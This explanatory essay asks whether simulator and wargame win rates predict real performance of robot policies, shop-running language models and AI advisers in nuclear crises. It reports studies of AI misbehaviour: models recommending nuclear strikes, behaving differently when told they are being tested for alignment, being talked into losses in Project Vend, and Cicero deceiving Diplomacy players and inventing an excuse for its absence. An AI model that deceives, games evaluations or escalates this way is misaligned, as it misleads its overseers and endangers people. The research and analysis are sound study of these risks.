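Newer robot programs follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "put the banana in the box." *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five of them on a real robot arm and in three conventional simulators, with 1,115 real attempts and 11,800 simulated ones. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the objects or the wording of the instructions. Averaged over these changes, the rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.70 for the simulator REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER.

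How well a simulator predicts real-world rankings can depend on what changes in the test. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in their real-world order when the wording changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the appearance of the scene changed. In that second case, it ranked the policy that was best in the real world fourth and the worst one second.

Five policies are also so few that a random ordering would produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time. *H2RBench* (2026) compared only four methods on each task, so it pooled four tasks before calculating a correlation.

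Letting the policies practise in REALM with a few demonstrations raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM was worse at predicting which changes would hurt the policies' performance than it had been with no practice, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator. Likewise, if the German fleet project's language models practised extensively in its simulator, they might mostly learn the simulator's quirks.

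Researchers have also begun to replace hand-built simulators with world models, AI systems that learn from video to predict what a robot's cameras will see after each movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's robotics team, compared one world model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations between simulated and real results on four tasks, but its simulated scores were slightly too high. A buyer could use either model to choose a policy, but not to find out how often it will fail.

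The best recent correlations between simulated and real results are very high. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in a world model and compared the results with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real trials, finding a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), another world model's estimates for six policies, each with 90 sessions, had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 with real results and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.002. The second test was easier in one way, because the researchers gave the model each policy's sequence of movements. The policies therefore didn't have to react to predicted images, which RoboWorld required.

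These results show that a simulator can rank systems almost as well as real trials do, but this is harder in wargames than in the robot tasks. Wargames last longer, and even in the eight-second episodes of the Google DeepMind study, an object sometimes appeared from nowhere. The robot also had no opponent trying to stop it. Unlike the wall-sliding programs in Habitat, the policies on the RoboArena leaderboard had not been trained to score well in the simulator that judged them. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw. This warning applies to an AI system that searches a wargame for unusual plans, because it does both.

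*GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets the stricter standard that a simulator should also preserve the risks seen in reality. Two robots may complete the same number of tasks while one breaks far more glasses. The Google DeepMind team used its world model to look for such risks. In one simulated scene, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team then set up the scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. The simulator only had to identify possible risks, because the team checked them in real trials.

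### How small errors add up

In a wargame, an error on one turn changes the starting position for the next. We can calculate how far off the win rate could be as a result.

Suppose the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most e on every turn, whatever the position and the players' orders. The error here is the total variation, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality. If an attack can only succeed or fail, and it succeeds 52 per cent of the time in the simulator and 50 per cent in reality, the total variation is 0.02.

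Now imagine a simulated war and a real one side by side. They start from the same position, have the same win condition and last H turns, and both players' strategies are fixed. Mathematicians can link the chance events in the two wars so that they turn out the same as often as possible, a technique called coupling. On any turn that starts from the same position in both wars, they will then reach the same next position with probability at least 1 − e. The players, who see the same things in both wars, give the same orders, so the wars stay identical for all H turns with probability at least (1 − e)^H. If they stay identical, the same side wins both. The two win probabilities can therefore differ only through wars that split apart at some point:

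|simulated win probability − real win probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H

The largest possible differences, in percentage points, are:

| Error per turn (e) | 10 turns | 20 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 18 | 63 |
| 0.02 | 18 | 33 | 87 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 64 | 99 |

If a simulator has an error of 0.02 per turn, a strategy that wins 80 per cent of simulated 20-turn games could have a real win rate of 47 per cent. For the ten-turn Merrow game, a simulated win rate of 70 per cent could correspond to a real one anywhere from 52 to 88 per cent.

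The 47 per cent can occur. Suppose that on each of 20 days in the simulator, there is a 2 per cent chance that an ally joins Aldia and wins the war for it. In the real world, the daily chance is the same, but the ally joins Borra and wins the war for Borra. In both cases, if no ally joins by the last day, Aldia wins 70 per cent of the time. No ally joins in about 67 per cent of wars, so Aldia's real win rate is 0.67 × 0.70 = 47 per cent. In the simulator, Aldia also wins the other 33 per cent of wars, so its win rate there is 80 per cent.

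Most simulators will be more accurate than this worst case, because some of their errors favour Aldia and others favour Borra. But a planner who searches for the plan with the highest win rate will tend to find plans for which the errors all favour the same side. Each win rate could be off by 33 points, so a planner relying on the bound alone would need a simulated lead of more than 66 points to be sure that one plan is better than another.

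The bound also assumes that somebody knows e. Finding out whether a single kind of attack succeeds 50 or 52 per cent of the time would take about 4,900 real attacks, at the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power. The bound holds only if the opponent plays the same strategy in the war as in the simulator. If real Borrans behave differently from simulated ones, the win rate can change by any amount, even if e is zero.

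### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs that fly simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, 5–0. That result is consistent with a long-run win rate against that pilot of between about 57 and 100 per cent.

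The simulation gave the program some advantages. The program received the other aircraft's exact position, which a pilot has to work out by looking. It also won by firing its gun while the two aircraft flew straight at each other, which pilots are not allowed to do in training because they could collide.

DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it. According to DARPA (2023), four teams flew their programs on it: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI (which had bought Heron), and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The managers had planned to start with smaller aircraft but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more. In 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first such tests in the air.

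Much had to change before the AI could dogfight in a real aircraft. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Air Force had long prohibited machine learning on its aircraft because of the risk, so safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says they never had to during the dogfights. The AI also had to follow human pilots' safety norms, and Breaking Defense reports that it never broke them. Under those norms, a program that relied on the head-on gun attacks of 2020 would have had to learn to fight differently.

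Nobody has published who won. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that asking who won didn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing. Secrecy may be part of the reason, but his answer was also reasonable, because the tests were meant to show that people could trust an AI to fly a fighter safely. Without the results, there is no real-world win rate to compare with the 5–0 in the simulator. The flights show that developers could get AI from a simulator into a real dogfight within about three years, but not whether the program that was best in the simulator was also best in the air, or whether any of the programs would beat a good pilot there.

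### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a shop is more like giving strategic advice than flying is, because a shopkeeper plans over months and deals with people who have their own goals. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, bargains by email and sets prices. Its score is the money in its account at the end. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182.

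In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office to see how the simulated results would carry over. In this experiment, Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks while people restocked them, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Employees talked it into giving discounts. It agreed to end the employee discount after one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, but it was offering discounts again within days.

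Phase two had newer models and better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare. Making the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped most. But the model was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that American law forbids such contracts. Another employee convinced it that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the AI "CEO" that supervised it, and it then announced that a member of staff was chief executive. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over as customers, they got it to give away its entire stock.

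Andon Labs used what it had learned to build a harder simulation, Vending-Bench 2, which includes suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. These changes should make the scores more informative, as turning off sliding did for Habitat, but Andon Labs could add only the problems it had already encountered.

Andon Labs's newer real businesses have had other problems. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco under a Claude-based manager called Luna, with $100,000 to spend. By September the balance was down to $60,000, and a reporter who visited found no other customers and little worth buying, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but people had to remind it of the attendance rules it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An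 AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. A café in Stockholm under a manager based on Google's Gemini took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the manager arranged the permits, electricity and hiring competently, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thinks earlier orders had dropped out of its working memory.

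Vending-Bench scores may still have some predictive value despite this result. A new shop usually loses money at first, and nobody ran a second shop on the same street with a human manager for comparison. A shop with staff is also a different business from a vending machine. Andon Labs has ranked more than 60 models in the simulation but has run only a few real businesses, each with different models, tools and customers. The improvement between the two phases of Project Vend is consistent with the simulation, where newer models generally earn more, but the tools also improved between phases and may explain some of the gain. To calculate a correlation like the roboticists', Andon Labs would have to give perhaps ten models identical shops and repeat the test several times with each model.

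A high balance in the simulated shop may not show how well a model handles people who try to mislead it. Much of the trouble in Project Vend came from customers who did this, and the simulation's first version had little of it. An enemy government would try much harder to mislead a model than office colleagues who were joking.

### How many wars would it take?

Matched trials are hard to arrange even in robotics, and they are impossible for wars because nobody can recreate a war's starting conditions. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) could check its simulated ranking against reality on only one task, with three policies, because it was so difficult to reproduce the simulated scenes accurately in a real room.

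Measuring a plan's real win rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 trials. A correlation of 0.7 between simulated and real win rates is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if it is based on at least nine plans. Testing nine plans 96 times each would require 864 wars between the same two countries, all starting from the same position.

Armed forces can repeatedly test some parts of a war, such as bridge crossings and drone attacks on parked vehicles, and use the results to reduce the simulator's error for those events. But they can't repeatedly test whether Borra would call in an ally, and that response may decide who wins the simulated war.

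## What do language models do when a wargame rewards winning?

A simulator could correctly predict whether Borra would call in an ally and still mislead Aldia's minister, because the minister may not want what the game rewards. A player who only has to hold Merrow on day ten can take risks that a government would refuse. Researchers can now study such risk-taking in detail, since language models will play through long crises and write down a reason for every move.

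### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The fullest record comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which reports a tournament at King's College London. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a race for mineral deposits, a plot to overthrow the government and a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack.

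On every turn, each model chose an action from a 30-step escalation ladder without seeing the other's choice. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn used such a ladder in the 1960s to rank moves in a crisis by severity. Payne's ladder runs from complete surrender, through sanctions, conventional attacks and nuclear threats, to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Each step has a number between −95 and 1,000, and the first actual use of a nuclear weapon is at 450. The models saw only descriptions of the steps, not the numbers.

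The simulator kept a single score, the balance of territory, which stood for every kind of advantage. A lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise, whoever was ahead when time ran out won. Three scenarios had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other four had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the models knew this. These are the wins and losses:

| | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
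|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) | 8–4 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) | 6–6 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) | 4–8 (33%) |

Payne excluded games in which a model played itself, so each overall rate is based on only 12 games and is very uncertain. The reversal between the first two columns is more striking than the overall ranking. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 when there was no deadline and lost all three when there was a deadline.

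Claude's 67 per cent is an average of 100 per cent in games without a deadline and 33 per cent in games with one, so it depends on how many of each Payne scheduled. If the rates in the table were exact, GPT-5.2 would overtake Claude if more than 71 per cent of the games had a deadline.

### How the scoring rewarded escalation

After each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two steps. In Claude's game against itself, one side was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened to destroy the enemy's cities (step 850), while its opponent made a lesser nuclear threat (step 350). The side that had been losing won on that turn.

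The threat was worth so much partly because both sides had already used nuclear weapons. Until someone does, Payne's simulator counts even the most serious nuclear threat as an ordinary one, worth 350. This rule keeps threats distinct from use, but it also gives players a reason to use a small nuclear weapon early, so that their later threats count in full.

Models that climbed higher on the escalation ladder generally won more often. In a typical game, Claude's highest step was about 850, with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne takes the results as support for Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage. But the simulator awards territory on that principle, so the games could hardly have contradicted it. Payne also finds that GPT-5.2's nuclear superiority was useless while opponents believed it would hold back. The scoring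 rule nearly guarantees this result too, because territory depends mainly on the moves players choose, not the weapons they own.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). No model ever chose any of the eight steps that concede something, even when it was losing badly. The win rates don't show either of these facts. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all actions. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

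A simpler explanation is that the game discouraged concessions. A side that conceded something while its opponent did anything more forceful would lose ground, and several scenarios included warnings that leaders who backed down would lose allies or invite new challenges. A sensible human who had been asked to win might never concede either. Testing whether the models are incapable of compromise would require a game that sometimes rewards it.

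Only the game GPT-5.2 played against itself had no nuclear use. For 40 turns neither side did more than hint at nuclear weapons, and they finished less than half a point apart. Many governments would consider this the best result of the tournament, but it adds nothing to any model's win rate. Similar restraint against the other models left GPT-5.2 with no wins in four games. In one of those defeats, it said its objective was to regain territory without sliding into nuclear war. A real president might well have the same objective, but the win rate counts only the regained territory.

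The simulator also included random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the action would go one to three steps further than the model had chosen. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final warning (950) in one game and a series of strikes on military targets (725) in the other. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

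According to Payne, both accidents happened on the last turn of games in which GPT-5.2 annihilated Gemini. An accident in this simulator helps the side that has it, because the higher step gains more territory. GPT-5.2 might have won both games anyway, but part of its 75 per cent win rate may be due to wars that started by accident.

### Was it the deadline?

The games with deadlines also had some of the most alarming scenarios. In one, each leader was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, the government faced destruction and its leader was invited to consider all options. GPT-5.2 may have escalated because of these briefings rather than the deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the tournament can't fully separate the two explanations.

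Some details do suggest that the deadline influenced GPT-5.2's choices. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in early rounds, when the simulator didn't enforce the time limit. On the last turn of one race for minerals, GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear strike by noting that it was behind and would have no later turn to recover.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the effect with a much simpler experiment. In each period, two identical models chose between attacking and doing nothing, and an attack by either side ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Games lasted at most ten periods. In one version the players knew this, and in the other they knew only that the length was uncertain.

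Game theory predicts that players will behave differently if they know when the game will end. In the tenth and last period, there is no future peace to protect, so each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both players can foresee this, so they have no peace to protect in the ninth period either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier period, back to the first. If the players don't know when the game will end, they have no known last period to reason back from, and keeping the peace can be worthwhile.

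The models behaved as the theory predicts. War broke out in 65 per cent of the 80 games in which the length was uncertain, and in all 80 in which the players knew the length. Anthropic's Sonnet went from no wars in 20 games of uncertain length to wars in all 20 games of known length. When the length was known, most wars began in the first period, and some models wrote out the backward induction before attacking. So part of the reversal in Payne's tournament could be a competent response to a fixed last turn, though Payne's game is far more complicated.

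Merrow has the same feature. Players know that the game stops after day ten, so they can use up their last brigade that day to keep the town. In a real war, Aldia's minister would have no army on day eleven. A designer could reduce this incentive by ending the game on a random day or by counting the remaining forces towards the result.

### Off-ramps until one side had to win

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report on a wargame in which AI players faced a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but found ways to avoid the nuclear war that League and Dawson had expected. When the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players stepped back again, without any demonstrations. In a third version, the analysts told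 Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

In the first two versions, the players had set their own aims, so League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They are cautious because their evidence is three cases with a few runs each. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had no set goals at first and let players describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They don't know which difference mattered.

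To find out, they propose running one scenario with one fixed version of a model and separately varying whether goals are set or free and whether moves are listed or free, which gives four combinations. If nuclear weapons were used in 50 per cent of games in one combination and 70 per cent in another, about 93 games of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. All four combinations would then take about 370 games, which fits their estimate of a few hundred.

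In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 matches with a prompt that stressed victory, and a rush to launch nuclear weapons dominated play. The paper attributes the rush largely to the game's rules, which have players launch secretly and simultaneously.

But models behave very differently even under identical rules. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a game and told them that their leadership expected them to win. Their country could launch a nuclear attack, which would destroy the opponent and win at once, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent varied how much of a valuable resource each side held and asked each question 30 times. Five of the models recommended launching this often when the prompt was in English:

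| | Losing (10% against 55%) | Level (30% each) | Winning (55% against 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

A country that is losing in this game can win only by launching, so the first column also gives each model's win rate. GPT-5.2 would rank first with 100 per cent, and Haiku, which nearly always accepted defeat, would rank last. In the third column, the country is sure to win whether or not it launches, so every model would have a win rate of 100 per cent. That score would not distinguish GPT-5.2, which destroyed a beaten opponent every time, from Opus, which never did.

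The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When Touchent told Sonnet to write out all its reasoning in English, its launch rate in the winning position rose from 40 to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

GPT-5.2 looks far more restrained in scenarios with no win condition. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 such crisis scenarios, none with a correct answer, and asked them to choose between no escalation and the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model, including GPT-5.2, chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 used them in every game with a deadline.

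When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or use only 4.2 percentage points more often. The frightening briefings in Payne's tournament are therefore less likely to explain GPT-5.2's behaviour on their own. However, Jensen's models answered single questions and had no opponent who kept pushing them, so the missing win condition may not explain the whole contrast with the tournament. The answers were also unstable, with models giving the same answer in all five attempts for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions.

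Models had escalated before in wargames without a win condition. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 run eight imaginary countries for 14 days. They scored the severity of the actions rather than who won. All the models escalated to some degree, even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare in that peaceful scenario, making up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. But a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions.

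That result is evidence against the idea that the win condition alone causes escalation. However, some of the countries were described as having conflicting goals, such as changing the world order, and Rivera and colleagues say they did too little testing without such conflicts. Overall, the evidence suggests that a goal of winning makes escalation much more likely, and that the size of the increase depends on the model and the prompt.

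### Do these games tell us about people?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda and the wargaming expert Andrew Reddie object to treating such games as wargames. They argue, much as Perla did, that a wargame is a way to study how people judge and decide under pressure. In their view, treating it as a search for the best strategy is a category error, and games between language models produce data about language models.

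Panda and Reddie also doubt that the models' escalation reveals anything deep about nuclear crises. Language models learn from published writing, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation. Panda and Reddie would like strategists to write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war, partly so that future models will learn from it.

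The idea fits one of Jensen and colleagues' findings especially well. Their models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. A literature full of threats might produce that pattern. The idea is less able to explain why GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in those scenarios but always did in Payne's deadline games, since its training was presumably the same.

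The objection is strong if the results are read as a warning about human crises. Nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games is weak evidence of what a human president would do, since human leaders have faced nuclear crises without using the weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human and simulated players in a wargame and found considerable agreement but also significant differences.

The objection is much weaker when the question is whether to trust an AI adviser. A government that plans to consult a language model in a crisis needs data about language models, and it would want to know that a deadline can make a cautious model recommend nuclear strikes. League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal more about models than about people, but they expect teams of humans and AI to make more decisions in future and think wargamers should study those teams too.

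In their Napoleonic wargames, they also found that the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. It seemed to be reciting history instead of analysing the current position. If a scenario resembles a famous campaign that went well, a model could win by reciting that campaign and still give no useful advice in a crisis without a precedent.

Part of Panda and Reddie's objection still applies to the win rates. Claude's 67 per cent came against two other language models, and its unbeaten record without a deadline owed much to GPT-5.2's passivity, which a human enemy might not share. A model's own choices, such as never conceding anything, are better evidence of the advice it might give than its win rate, which depends just as much on its opponents. Even those choices may change from one version to the next. Newer models have already replaced all three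 of Payne's, and testers now work with successors such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### When a model recognises a test

All these experiments assume that a model would behave in much the same way in a real crisis. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how easily a model's view of war can change. Twenty models played the leader of a country who could start a war to force another government to change its policy. They saw forecasts of five things, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and rated their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. In half the trials, Chupilkin added one sentence at the beginning: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

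The extra sentence lowered willingness in all 20 models, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had more influence than any other forecast for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but for only eight with it. This was mainly because success had less influence, rather than because all the models gave more weight to deaths.

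Chupilkin points out that the experiment doesn't show that the models were being deceptive. The added sentence revealed both that they were in a test and what the tester was looking for, and they may simply have responded to the second cue. Touchent's prompt gave the opposite cue by stating that the leadership expected a win. An adviser that adapts so readily to what it thinks its audience wants could be dangerous in a real crisis, whether or not it can recognise a test.

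If a model suspects its situation isn't real, the results could be wrong in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated computer systems, says that a model may misbehave more than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nothing seems to be at stake. It may misbehave less if it thinks someone is testing its values. For most of the models studied, the written reasoning in a majority of runs discussed whether internet services were simulated.

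A wargame could make a model either less or more cautious. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in a board game. Calling it a game evidently made them less cautious. A model that thought the same scenario was a safety test might be more cautious than it would be in real life.

*SayDo* (2026) found signs of the second effect in language models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent otherwise, though the tasks that aroused suspicion may also have differed in other ways. A model that recognises a test can still behave badly if it misjudges what the test is for. In one case, a model guessed that it was in a test and that the right answer might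 be to refuse, but decided that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, which played in Payne's tournament, mentioned being in a test of its values much more often during such tests than in ordinary use. It showed no sign of this suspicion in tests of ability. A wargame that counts wins looks more like a test of ability, so GPT-5.2 may not have behaved unusually well in Payne's games, but it could still have treated them as mere games.

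More realistic scenarios would only partly help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the worst risks arise in tasks that nobody currently gives AI models. A model given command of a nuclear arsenal has good reason to doubt that the arsenal exists. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, but a more capable model might not believe it.

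Researchers can measure how much a model's advice depends on how a crisis is labeled. They could present the same crisis as a game, a staff exercise and a real emergency, and compare the model's recommendations. If the model recommends a nuclear strike in the game and a ceasefire in the emergency, its win rate in the game is a poor guide to its advice in the emergency.

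## Does a win rate show whether a system deceives or can be deceived?

An AI system can win Merrow by fooling Borra, lose it by believing Borra, or keep it by lying to Aldia's own allies. The win rate records only who held the town. A minister choosing an adviser also needs to know whether the system deceived anyone or was deceived. The ability to fool an enemy may be useful, but an adviser that the enemy can fool, or that misleads the minister, is dangerous.

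Being good at deceiving doesn't guarantee being good at detecting deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the hidden-role game Among Us, notes earlier findings that models built to reason at length are often excellent at deceiving but worse at detecting deception. Such a model could have a high win rate against trusting opponents and still do badly against a good liar.

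### Scouts who never lie

Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents, dummy equipment and fake radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main attack would come near Calais. Most combat simulators leave out this kind of deception. They may hide Borra's troops or give Aldia's scouts a random chance of error, but they don't let Borra forge a report, plant evidence or tamper with a sensor. In Stratego, the game Ataraxos mastered, players can't see what their opponent's pieces are, but every piece they see on the board is really there.

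Suppose Aldia again has to guard either the bridge or the landing place, with the same chances of keeping the town as before, but now receives a scout's report first. The simulated scouts are right 90 per cent of the time. A program that always believes them wins 84 per cent of games if Borra uses the bridge (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30) and 76 per cent if Borra uses boats (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40). If a real Borra can forge the report, it will attack over the bridge while the scouts report boats:

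| | Scouts make random errors | Borra forges the report |
|---|---|---|
| Program that believes the report | 76% or more | 30% |
| Program that tosses a coin | 60% | 60% |

The simulator ranks the trusting program first, but the program comes last against a forger. This weakness would not show up in any number of games with honest scouts. The program stays ahead of the coin-tosser only while Borra's forgeries succeed less than 44 per cent of the time, because above that rate the reports are wrong more often than right.

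Bluffing in poker is a narrower skill, because a player can lie only about which cards they hold. In Texas hold 'em, a player who has looked at their own two cards knows that an opponent must have one of 1,225 possible two-card hands. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. It counts the poker program Pluribus's bluffs as deception, along with AlphaStar's feints, in which it sent troops one way to distract from an attack elsewhere.

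That makes it possible to calculate how often to bluff. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last round, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or nothing bets another 100. The opponent must put in 100 for a chance to win 200, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. A player who bluffs that often can't be exploited. An intelligence officer can't make the same calculation for Borra, because nobody can list everything that Borra might fake.

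### How Cicero combined planning with talk

Words matter much more in the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately before each turn and their promises aren't binding. Meta's program Cicero played this version against people in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked.

Cicero had a language model that wrote messages and a planner that chose moves. The team trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 online games. The planner used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do, then chose Cicero's best moves in response. It made a new plan every time Cicero sent or received a message. The planner gave the language model an "intent", a list of planned moves for Cicero and desired moves for the other player, and the language model wrote a message to match.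 Filters then removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan, or would make the plan less likely to succeed, for instance by warning a player of a planned attack.

The team took several steps to make Cicero honest. They trained the model that labelled messages with intents on examples in which players seemed to be telling the truth, and they had Cicero base its messages on the moves it really planned for that turn. When it chose its final orders, it also gave some weight to what it had said:

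score of a set of orders = expected value + 0.003 × ln(probability that a human would give those orders after the same conversation)

The weight was small, at 0.003. Suppose a human would keep a certain promise 90 per cent of the time and break it in one particular way 1 per cent of the time. The promise then adds 0.003 × ln(90) ≈ 0.0135 to the score for keeping it, relative to breaking it that way. If value means the expected share of the points, Cicero would break the promise to gain 1.4 percentage points.

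Cicero relied on predicting whether a message's sender would benefit from doing something other than what they said, not on judging whether the message was a lie. In one example, Cicero was playing France and offered England a truce. When England agreed but asked for too much, Cicero withdrew its fleet as a friendly gesture and kept its armies on the coast in case of an attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who had not been told it was a program. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had made its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

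Park and colleagues went through the transcripts and disagreed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to protect England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise. Since the plan to attack came before the promise, Cicero hadn't simply changed its mind. In another case, Cicero broke down for ten minutes. When a player asked why it had been absent, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

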